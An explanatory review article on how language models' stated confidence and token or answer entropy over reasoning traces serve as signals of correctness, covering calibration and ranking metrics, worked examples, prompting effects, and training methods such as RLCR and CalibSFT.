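# Stated Confidence and Reasoning-Trace Entropy as Signals of Whether a Language Model Is Right

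## The two signals, what they are used for and how they are scored

A large language model answers a question by continuing the text, and its wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones. An evaluator with an answer key can easily tell them apart, but most questions that people ask models have no key. The evaluator then needs a number that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Two candidates are easy to obtain. The evaluator can ask the model how confident it is, or calculate how spread out the probabilities were that the model computed while reasoning.

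By 2020 researchers were already comparing language models' probabilities with their accuracy. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's models could give well-calibrated probabilities that their own answers were true, provided the prompt included some examples. As of 2026, few developers publish such comparisons. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of benchmark scores but no figure for how well confidence matched accuracy.

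### From tokens to reasoning traces

Language models process text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every step, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Nearly all the probability falls on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it spreads over many tokens after "Let us try". The software then draws one token from this probability distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

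Temperature is a setting that changes the token probabilities before the software draws a token. Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 these become 94% and 6%, and at temperature 2 they become 67% and 33%. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token.

The draws depend on a random number generator, whose output is fixed by a number called the sampling seed. With a different seed, the same model may answer the same question differently. In an example from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), a model given identical instructions sometimes named the right target for the drug sotorasib (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (KRAS G12D). *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also lists the wording of the input,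 the model's parameters and the token probabilities as sources of variation.

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) tested a small reasoning model whose traces averaged 3,761 tokens on competition mathematics and 2,081 on grade-school word problems. The model produces a probability distribution for each token, so an evaluator has to reduce thousands of distributions to one score per trace.

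### Stated confidence, token entropy and answer entropy

Stated confidence, which papers call verbalized confidence, is the probability of being right that a model reports when a prompt asks for it. The model may give a number from 0 to 100 or choose from a few phrases ranging from "very sure" to "very unsure". The signal works for almost any task and needs no access to the model's internals, so an evaluator can get it even from a commercial system that returns only text. But it is generated text like the rest of the answer, and it changes with the phrasing of the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that it reflects both whether the model has information about its own uncertainty and whether its wording conveys that information accurately. A bad result does not show which of the two failed.

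Token entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are, and is averaged or otherwise summarised over a trace. It is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. DeepConf, a method introduced in *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses a related score called token confidence, which is the negative of the average log probability of the k most likely next tokens. When the distribution is peaked, every candidate but the first has a tiny probability with a very negative logarithm, so the score is high. Both scores require token probabilities, and commercial services expose at most the top 20 at each step. Both describe the next token rather than the answer, so the model may split the probability evenly between "so" and "therefore" even when the result of the calculation is not in doubt.

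Answer entropy measures how spread out a model's final answers are when the evaluator samples several traces for the same question. The evaluator must first group free-text answers, since "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are the same answer. Entropy over answers grouped by meaning is usually called semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten samples per question to compute it, which takes about ten times as much compute as generating one answer. A simpler measure is agreement, the share of samples that match the most common answer. Neither measure can detect a mistake that the model makes in every sample, because identical answers have no spread.

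### Four uses

The most familiar use is flagging likely errors. A system holds back the answers with the worst scores, sends them to a person, or declines to answer. This use compares the scores of answers to different questions, and the drawback of caution is the number of right answers that are also held back.

Another use of a confidence signal is to choose among several sampled answers to the same question. Sampling a question many times and returning the most common answer, known as majority voting or self-consistency, raises accuracy but takes a lot of compute. Fu and colleagues report that raising one model's accuracy from 68% to 82% on a 2025 mathematics competition took 511 extra traces per question and 100 million extra tokens. DeepConf tries to improve the vote by keeping only the most confident tenth, or nine tenths, of the traces and weighting their votes by confidence. A score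 that reflects only how hard the question is doesn't help here, because it is the same for every candidate answer.

Someone running a deployed model may care less about single answers than about overall accuracy, such as what share of last week's chemistry answers were right, and may need to estimate it without an answer key. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) summarised the token entropies of each response in a few statistics, trained a small classifier on two benchmarks with known answers, and averaged its predictions on each of eight benchmarks not used in training. When one training benchmark was very easy and the other very hard, the estimates for eight of nine models correlated with true accuracy at 0.90 or better and were off by 3 to 13 percentage points on average.

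The last use is estimating how hard a problem is, which can help to decide how much computation to spend on it or which model should get it. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) defined difficulty as the share of other models that fail on a problem, and tested whether one model's signals reveal it. On two sets of mathematics problems, the rank correlation with difficulty was about 0.51 for semantic entropy and about 0.25 for mean token entropy. A model may be confident and right on a problem that most others fail, or unsure about one that most others solve.

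### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It describes the model rather than the signal, so two models with 90% accuracy can differ a good deal in how well their scores identify the 10% of answers that are wrong.

Confidence is well calibrated when it matches how often answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A perfect score is zero. The result depends on the bin boundaries, which papers rarely justify. A low ECE is also easy to get. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias,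 2026) describes a score that assigns 0.6 to every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time. This score is perfectly calibrated but can't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The Brier score closes that loophole. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25. Poor calibration and failure to separate right answers from wrong ones both raise the score, so the score alone cannot show which of the two is the problem.

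AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, looks at ranking only. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher score; AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. (For entropy, where low values should go with right answers, the evaluator flips the sign first.)

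AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that keeps the order, such as halving every number or squeezing all of them towards 1, leaves it unchanged. Such a rescaling does affect calibration, because it changes the gap between confidence and accuracy. Platt scaling, for instance, is used to improve calibration by fitting an S-shaped curve that turns raw scores into probabilities. *Pinocchio* (2026) reports that fitting one curve per model, on 100 samples, reduced ECE and left AUROC unchanged. However, *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) points out that no correction that works on the score alone and preserves its order can add discrimination that the score lacks. An evaluator can therefore repair bad calibration with a modest set of marked answers, but needs a different signal to repair a bad ranking.

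This is also why studies that compare several signals tend to prefer AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) leaves calibration measures aside because models often report confidence on a distorted scale, and because agreement among, say, five samples can take only a few values. ECE is even less suited to token entropy, which is not a probability of being right and must first be converted into one with a fitted curve.

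Within-problem AUROC measures how well a score separates right from wrong answers to the same problem. The evaluator computes AUROC for each problem separately, then averages over problems. Pooled AUROC, which is computed over all answers together, can be high even when the score can't separate right from wrong answers within a problem. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are right, and all ten get a score of 1. One answer to the hard question is right, and all ten get a score of 0. Pooled AUROC over the twenty answers is 0.9. Within each question it is 0.5 because the ten scores are tied, so the score distinguishes the easy question from the hard one but doesn't help in picking an answer to either.

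Measuring this takes more data than many studies collect. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) notes that one attempt per problem leaves no pairs to compare. A pooled AUROC then measures only the ranking of problems. Repeated sampling helps somewhat, but a problem counts only if the model got it right on some attempts and wrong on others. Mallappa sampled 16 traces for each of 200 competition problems, and 31 of those problems qualified. Of 300 grade-school problems, 96 qualified.

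### Ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 95% confidence in five answers, four of which are right, and 85% confidence in the other five, one of which is right.

The first group is right 80% of the time, a gap of 0.15 from its stated confidence. The second is right 20% of the time, a gap of 0.65. Each group holds half of the answers, so ECE is the plain average of the two gaps, 0.40. For AUROC, pairing each of the five right answers with each of the five wrong ones gives 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 pairs, the two tie in 8, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 1. Counting each tie as half gives 20 out of 25, an AUROC of 0.80.

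So the signal ranks the answers well but is badly overconfident. The table compares it, on the same ten answers, with a corrected version that replaces 95% with 80% and 85% with 20%, and with a version that assigns 50% to every answer.

| Confidence attached to the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 85% (as stated) | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 80% and 20% (corrected) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
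| 50% and 50% (constant) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Before correction, the stated confidences have a worse Brier score than a constant 50%, even though they contain information and the constant contains none. The correction is perfect only because it uses the same answers it is scored on, and it would do worse on new questions.

The example also shows how much ECE depends on the bins. Halving both stated numbers, to 47.5% and 42.5%, leaves AUROC at 0.80. If each value has its own bin, ECE is 0.275. If the bins are ten points wide, both values fall in the 40% to 50% bin, the overconfident group offsets the underconfident one, and ECE drops to 0.05.

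Real systems produce the same combination. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested a model called Microsoft-Decision-1 on medical examination questions and case vignettes, and the model's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.811 and an ECE of 0.331.

### Reliable for what?

Whether the signal in the ten-answer example is reliable depends on how it is used. A reviewer with time to check half of the answers should check the five at 85%, which include four of the five errors. A system that accepts everything above 80% will accept all ten answers, half of them wrong. A manager who reads average confidence as an estimate of accuracy will report 90% for a model that is right 50% of the time. A researcher who wants to choose among samples for the same problem learns nothing from the example, because each answer is to a different question.

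Pooled AUROC is the natural starting point for scoring how well a signal flags errors, but even with a fairly high AUROC, filtering out errors can mean discarding many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the highest they found in published work on factual questions, the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or above.

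AUROC also does not show how well a particular threshold will work. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports the same AUROC, 0.865, for two models, Mercury Decide and Clef. When they gave an answer a probability of 0.90 or more, Mercury Decide was wrong 7.4% of the time and Clef 3.4%. A hospital that wants to accept confident answers without review should look at that error rate first. Underconfidence causes a different problem, because correct answers are held back. In the rheumatology test, a 0.90 threshold on GPT-6 Luna's probabilities held back 37 answers in Spanish, of which three were wrong, and 45 in English, of which four were wrong.

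Within-problem AUROC is the appropriate metric when a signal is used to choose among samples. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) introduced a measure of this kind because confidence-weighted voting depends on it. The measure pairs right and wrong answers to the same question and counts how often the right one has the higher confidence. A high AUROC pooled across questions is weak evidence that a score can do this. Zhou and colleagues tested four token-level scores on five models and found that, in every combination, the score was better at separating questions than at separating answers to one question. For GPT-OSS-20B, the within-question figure was close to chance. Gains in voting accuracy don't isolate the quality of the score, since they also depend on the candidates and the voting rule. On one 2025 competition, DeepConf kept the 10% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces with the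 most confident endings and reached 99.9% accuracy, compared with 97.0% for a plain majority vote. On another, the same filter lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%.

When a signal is used to estimate accuracy without an answer key, the figure to report is the gap between estimated and true accuracy on whole batches. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found almost no relation between the size of this gap and how well a signal spots single errors, with differences in AUROC accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in the gap. Their explanation is that entropy is noisy but not badly biased, so the noise averages out over a batch but makes individual answers hard to compare. A team could reasonably trust such a signal for a weekly accuracy estimate but not let it reject individual answers.

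## Asking a model how confident it is

An evaluator who asks a model how confident it is has to choose what scale to use, when to ask and how to read the reply. These choices affect both the number and what it means.

### Numbers, categories and options

Researchers usually ask the model for a number from 0 to 100. The main alternative is a labelled scale. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) used ten categories, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Their main comparison between models came out the same way when they used only the labels or only the numbers.

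The format can still matter for a particular model. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked Gemma 4 31B to state its confidence as a number on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. More than 98% of the replies were 100, which made them almost useless for ranking answers. With the same model and questions, a ten-point labelled scale gave enough variation to analyse.

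An evaluator can also ask for several answers with a probability for each. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, recall from earlier work that a model may give one answer with 100% confidence and, when sampled again, a different answer with 95%. At most one of those numbers can be reasonable, and asking for all the candidates at once at least puts them side by side. But Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that the choice of prompt made little difference to accuracy or calibration on four reasoning models, which are models trained to write a long trace before answering. They compared a plain request with prompts that asked for step-by-step thinking, a confidence at every step, or five guesses with a confidence for each.

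On multiple-choice questions, an evaluator with access to token probabilities can use the probability of each option letter instead of asking the model how confident it is. On the four non-reasoning models Kumaran tested, these probabilities separated right from wrong answers better (AUROC 0.62 to 0.80) than stated confidence did (0.51 to 0.68). On reasoning models the advantage disappeared, and stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four of seven comparisons. Kumaran attributes this to a reasoning model's uncertainty being spread over the whole trace, which leaves little of it at the answer letter.

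### Before or after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's stated confidence estimates different things before and after reasoning. Before reasoning, the model has only the question, so it can at best estimate how often its attempts at that question succeed. After reasoning, it also has a trace and an answer, so it can estimate how likely that particular answer is to be right.

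Suppose a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts. The ideal early report is 60% confidence on every attempt, while the ideal late report is high on the six successes and low on the four failures. The early report could help decide whether to send the problem to a stronger model, but it couldn't help choose among the ten answers.

### The printed number and the expected value

A model that prints "0.9" may have come close to printing "0.8". The printed number hides this, but the token probabilities show it. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, computed an expected value for models that report confidence as a decimal with one digit after the point:

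c = P(1) + P(0) × E[d] / 10

Here P(1) and P(0) are the probabilities that the number starts with 1 or 0, rescaled to add up to 1, and E[d] is the average of the first decimal digit, weighted by probability. Suppose the number has a 5% probability of starting with 1. If it starts with 0, the first decimal digit is 9 with probability 60%, 8 with 30% and 5 with 10%. The most likely output is 0.9. E[d] is 8.3, so the expected value is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.83, or about 0.84.

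On Qwen3-8B, with no further training, using the expected value instead of the printed number raised AUROC from 0.644 to 0.765 in mathematics and from 0.690 to 0.782 in code. ECE fell only slightly, from 0.472 to 0.442 in mathematics and from 0.418 to 0.389 in code. The digit probabilities therefore contained ranking information that was lost in the printed number, mostly because right and wrong answers were given the same value, but the model was about as overconfident either way. When token probabilities are available, the expected value is the better choice for ranking.

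### What the printed number is made of

Models asked to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 use very few of the 101 possible values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right 85% of the time when it did.

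AUROC still ranged from 0.74 to 0.88. An AUROC in this range is possible with few distinct values, as in the ten-answer example above, which had only two and reached 0.80.

The rounding is a bigger problem when someone has to set a threshold. The strictest possible threshold accepts only answers with a stated confidence of 100, and on these benchmarks it accepts 68.4% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, 21% of which are wrong. An operator who wants an error rate of 5% can't reach it by setting a threshold on stated confidence.

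Dai and Wang also varied the confidence scale. A range of 0 to 20 worked better than 0 to 100 for every model, while 0 to 5 was too coarse. They measured metacognitive efficiency, a ratio that reaches 1 when confidence captures all the available information about which answers are right. Changing the range from 0 to 100 to 0 to 20 raised it modestly without extra computation, from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick.

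On the more unusual scales, the stated number depended only loosely on the range. When the prompt set the range at 60 to 100, the replies stayed bunched near the top, even though a 95 on that scale is only 87.5% of the way up. Round numbers also remained common on ranges such as 0 to 73. The replies seem to come largely from a habit of writing certain numerals after the word "confidence".

Some of the remaining variation comes from the test format. Yoon and colleagues examined a few cases where non-reasoning models had a surprisingly high AUROC on multiple-choice questions. These models tended to report 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they picked the nearest one. Finding a worked-out answer among the options is evidence that it is correct, but open questions don't provide that evidence, so an AUROC from a multiple-choice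 benchmark may not carry over to them.

### Wording, language and phrases in the trace

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning should not change the model's confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11 models for ten methods of estimating confidence, including stated confidence. With most methods, scores varied little across equivalent prompts that led to equivalent answers. The more common failure was that scores hardly changed when the meaning of the answer did.

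Pooled AUROC can miss that failure, as the earlier two-question example showed, and so can ECE. Xia and colleagues simulated an estimator that uses only the difficulty of each question, and it had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01. An evaluator can detect such an estimator by pairing the same question with different answers and checking whether the confidence changes.

Changing what the prompt asks for has a larger effect than paraphrasing it. Mei and colleagues gave a fresh copy of each model the earlier reasoning trace and asked for a new confidence in the old answer. On average, a neutral request slightly worsened calibration, while a request to look for flaws improved it. The effects varied by model. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini became less overconfident, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its replies giving a confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

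There is less evidence about switching languages. In the rheumatology test described earlier, the number of answers below the threshold differed too little between Spanish and English to support a conclusion, so a threshold set in one language still needs checking in the other.

Some phrases in the trace also correlate with confidence. *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis* (Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026) collected traces from nine models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions and used regression to find which word sequences predict confidence, measured as the probability of the chosen option rather than a printed number. In one DeepSeek model, phrases containing "perhaps", "maybe" and "option" went with higher confidence, and those containing "double check" and "make mistake" went with lower confidence, so a reader who takes "perhaps" as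 a sign of doubt would often be misled.

It is much less clear whether the phrases cause the confidence. Ozaki and colleagues told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly tied to high confidence, and they report better calibration without a loss of performance. But in their own results for a DeepSeek model distilled into Llama, accuracy fell from 0.620 to 0.251 while ECE fell from 0.245 to 0.079. Telling the models to use the phrases should have made calibration worse, yet it lowered ECE in five of the nine models. Almost any odd instruction about style seems to disturb the confidence, so the experiment provides little evidence about these phrases in particular.

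### Does more reasoning improve the report?

Podolak and Verma make the strongest case that reasoning makes a model's stated confidence a better signal of whether it is right. They gave a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model 270 open questions, about half of them mathematics and half factual recall. They controlled the length of the reasoning trace by cutting it off when it ran too long and adding "Wait," when the model stopped early. Without any reasoning, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80. Average confidence in right answers stayed near 95%, while confidence in wrong ones fell to about 80%.

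On the factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but accuracy only from 51% to 53%, so better answers don't fully explain the gain in AUROC.

Podolak and Verma suggest that the model must write out alternatives before it can judge its confidence, because it has no internal measure to consult, and that its stated confidence then summarizes what it wrote. To test this, they gave the traces to a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the answers considered in each trace and estimated how likely each was to be the final one. At about 3,400 tokens, the spread of those estimates detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841. DeepSeek's own stated confidence reached 0.851.

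An outside reader given the trace did about as well as the model itself. But their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often differed over which answers were doubtful, and their similar performance doesn't show that they used the same information. Podolak and Verma had also instructed DeepSeek to keep re-examining its confidence while reasoning, so some of the improvement may come from that instruction rather than from longer reasoning. The 270 questions also mixed grade-school and competition problems, which can inflate a pooled AUROC.

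Yoon and colleagues found a similar benefit when they compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning model did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a DeepSeek model built on Qwen2.5 had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary Qwen2.5 model, at nearly the same accuracy. AUROC improved much less, from 0.769 to 0.782. The printed results for Qwen3's thinking mode are identical to those for another model, QwQ, on every dataset. This looks like a copying error, which would affect six of the 36 comparisons.

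Mei and colleagues conclude instead that reasoning models become more overconfident as they reason more deeply, but their averages show calibration improving with depth. They could vary the depth for only two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, at a low, medium and high setting. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. The exception was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong, where accuracy hardly rose and ECE went up.

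They also emphasize a result from questions that a model got wrong at every depth. On these, o3-mini's ECE rose by 7 percentage points from low to high reasoning depth, and Claude's rose by 2. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when every answer is wrong, ECE equals the average confidence, so any general rise in confidence counts as worse calibration. The same rise would count as an improvement among right answers, which this subset excludes. The result does show that more reasoning doesn't make these models less confident in their persistent mistakes.

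Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report the clearest harm from longer reasoning, but on a different task. They took 300 statements from reports by the UN's climate panel, hid the scientists' confidence label (low, medium, high or very high), and asked models to guess it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a small reasoning budget, a difference of ten statements. It fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. On average, the guesses were 6% too confident without reasoning and 21.3% too confident at 384 tokens. Letting the model search the web raised accuracy to 88.3%.

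A model could judge its own answers well and still do badly on this task, because it has to recall or infer what a panel of experts decided. The results show that a longer trace can make a model's judgement about evidence more certain, but they don't measure whether its stated confidence is lower when its own answers are wrong.

Differences in task and budget explain much of the disagreement. Podolak and Verma's biggest gain came from the first few hundred tokens, and Yoon and colleagues likewise compared long reasoning with ordinary step-by-step answers. Mei and colleagues compared a reasoning model with itself at higher settings, so their comparison started after that first gain. In their data, calibration improved where extra reasoning led to better answers and worsened where there was nothing to work out. But budget alone can't explain Lacombe and colleagues' result, because their models'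 guesses went wrong within the same few hundred tokens that helped DeepSeek.

The choice of metric also matters. After reasoning, DeepSeek still reported about 80% confidence in its wrong answers, so its confidence was very poorly calibrated even though it ranked right answers above wrong ones well. Both camps could therefore be right about the same model if one measures ranking and the other measures calibration.

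Calibration may also be worst at moderate reasoning lengths. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes three stages as the reasoning budget grows. With short traces, the model catches slips and its calibration improves. With moderate traces, it settles on an answer without much checking, and ECE is at its worst. With long traces, it sometimes recovers from a wrong start, and ECE falls again, though some overconfidence remains. Lacombe and colleagues' accuracy figures show a similar dip. Nobody has yet run the same models through all of these tasks and budgets with both ECE and AUROC, so an evaluator should measure both at the budget the system will actually use. Asking for a confidence without any reasoning is the only setting that has little to recommend it.

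### Correctness or commitment

Kumaran asks whether stated confidence is an estimate of correctness. In his experiment, a model first answered a question and reported its confidence, without being told that a choice would follow. It then saw its own answer again and had to choose between showing it to a user and replying "I don't know". For each set of results, Kumaran computed one AUROC for how well the confidence reports predicted whether the answer was right, and another for how well the same reports predicted the later choice.

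Averaged over 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and format, the AUROC was 0.16 higher for the choice. The gap was about as large in reasoning models as in the others. Option probabilities showed no such gap.

The gap could appear even if the reported confidence reflects only how likely the model thinks its answer is to be correct. Suppose the report is an honest but noisy estimate of correctness, and the model withholds every answer whose reported confidence falls below some cut-off. The report would then predict perfectly whether the model answers, but only imperfectly whether the answer is correct.

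In reply, Kumaran removed everything from the stated confidence that the option probabilities could predict, then tested the remainder. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should be noise. In the non-reasoning models, it still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. So stated confidence contains information about the model's later behaviour that is unrelated to whether the model is right.

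The argument depends on option probabilities being a good stand-in for the model's evidence, which holds reasonably well for non-reasoning models. The stripping is less convincing for reasoning models, even though the raw gap is just as large, because their stated confidence often ranked answers better than the option probabilities did.

Kumaran also trained a simple classifier on Gemma 4 31B's internal activations right after it answered, before any mention of withholding the answer. The classifier predicted whether the model would later withhold the answer with an AUROC of about 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Shifting the activations along a direction associated with stated confidence changed how often the model withheld answers. This is in tension with Podolak and Verma's view that there is no inner gauge of confidence. Perhaps there is one,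 but it mostly reflects how ready the model is to stand by an answer, and the evidence about correctness has to come from the reasoning trace.

Stated confidence is still of some use as an error signal, because models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in every combination. But a model's refusal to answer when its confidence is low doesn't independently confirm that the confidence was accurate, since both may come from the same internal state.

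### Training a model to report better

Developers can also train the report directly. Much of the training of reasoning models uses automatic checking: the model attempts a problem several times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. A reward for correctness alone gives the model no reason to admit doubt. RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, adds a penalty based on the Brier score:

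R = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 10% confidence gets −0.01. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, and stating the true chance is always best. A model also gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating low confidence in it, because the reward is at most zero for a wrong answer and at least zero for a right one.

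Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward, using three random seeds. On code, ECE was 0.075, compared with 0.182 after rewarding correctness alone, and AUROC was 0.815, compared with 0.753. Accuracy was a little lower, at 55.3% compared with 58.1%. Calibration transferred poorly between domains, with an ECE of 0.228 when they trained the model on mathematics and tested it on code.

The reward has the right optimum, but training may never reach it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that before training, three models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. The model learns only from the confidence values it produces. With eight attempts per question, a common setting, at least two thirds of the groups of eight would contain no confidence below 50%. Wang and colleagues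 prove more generally that training pushes the model towards or away from any value in proportion to how often the model already produces it.

In their run of RLCR on Qwen3-8B, the model's stated confidence therefore stayed on a few high values. ECE fell because the model shifted between those values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy, but AUROC did not improve. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on Math500, an easier mathematics benchmark, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

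Fan and colleagues saw the same bunching but a much better AUROC in mathematics, 0.831 after RLCR compared with 0.644 before training. Training on correctness alone raised it to 0.775, so the calibration reward accounts for only part of the gain. Their prompt also makes the model write down possible errors in its solution before it states its confidence, which may explain some of the difference between the two teams' results.

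Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of ordinary training on examples before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace the confidence stated in each with a target halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own mark (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. Because the model always or never solves many of the questions, 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, and training on them directly would replace one cluster of confidence values with two. Wang and colleagues therefore draw equally many examples for each target value. The model learns confidence from all of these examples but reasoning only from the right ones, so that it learns to express doubt without learning to reproduce mistakes. Reinforcement learning then starts with a model that states a wide range of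 confidence values. Across 16 benchmarks and five versions of reinforcement learning, adding CalibSFT reduced calibration error and improved ranking at similar accuracy.

Mixing the two targets pulls the ideal stated confidence towards the model's average accuracy on the question, as Fan and colleagues show for a similar mixture. With equal weights, the ideal confidence would be about 70% for an answer that is 90% likely to be right on a question the model solves half the time. The later training in CalibSFT can correct this bias.

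CALIBER avoids the mixture by asking the model for its confidence twice, once before it reasons and once after it answers. Finlay and colleagues train the first confidence towards the success rate over all attempts at the question, and the second towards the mark for that one answer. On a mathematics benchmark, their 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE 52.5% lower than the best method that asks only once, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. It also had the lowest ECE on GPQA and TriviaQA, which it was not trained on. The difference between the two confidences may also be useful, because it shows whether reasoning made the model more or less confident on each question.

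## Computing entropy from a reasoning trace

To get one uncertainty score for a whole reasoning trace, an evaluator has to score each token's probability distribution and then combine the scores. There are several ways to do each step.

### Scoring one token

The entropy of the next token is

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

The sum is over every token v in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the probability of that token. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, H is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.47 bits. Two tokens at 0.5 each give 1 bit, the same as a coin toss, and a token with a probability of 1 gives 0 bits. Many papers use natural logarithms and report entropy in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

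The formula for DeepConf's token confidence, which covers only the k most likely tokens, is

C = −(1/k) Σ log p(j)

Entropy multiplies each token's log probability by the token's probability, so unlikely tokens add little. Token confidence gives all k tokens equal weight, so it depends mostly on how improbable the tokens ranked below the most likely one are.

The two scores can therefore disagree. With k = 3, probabilities of 49.9%, 49.9% and 0.2% give an entropy of 1.02 bits and a token confidence of 2.53. Probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% give a lower entropy, 0.57 bits, but also a lower token confidence, 2.03. The first distribution, nearly an even split between two tokens, is therefore less certain by entropy but more certain by token confidence.

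The choice of score matters on real traces. Zhou and colleagues averaged token confidence (with k = 20) and entropy over complete traces from five models on three benchmarks. Within-problem AUROC was 0.615 for token confidence and 0.532 for entropy. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 0.672 and 0.499, so mean entropy was no better than chance for choosing among that model's answers to the same problem. For Gemma 4-E4B the two scores did about equally well.

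### What an average hides

The simplest summary of a trace is the mean entropy of its tokens. Suppose a trace has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 have an entropy of 1 bit and the rest 0.02 bits. Its mean is (20 + 19.6) / 1,000, or about 0.04 bits. A trace of 2,000 tokens with 40 one-bit tokens and the rest at 0.02 bits has the same mean, though the model faced twice as many uncertain choices. Summing the entropy instead gives 39.6 and 79.2 bits, but a sum grows with the length of the trace, and length is itself related to correctness.

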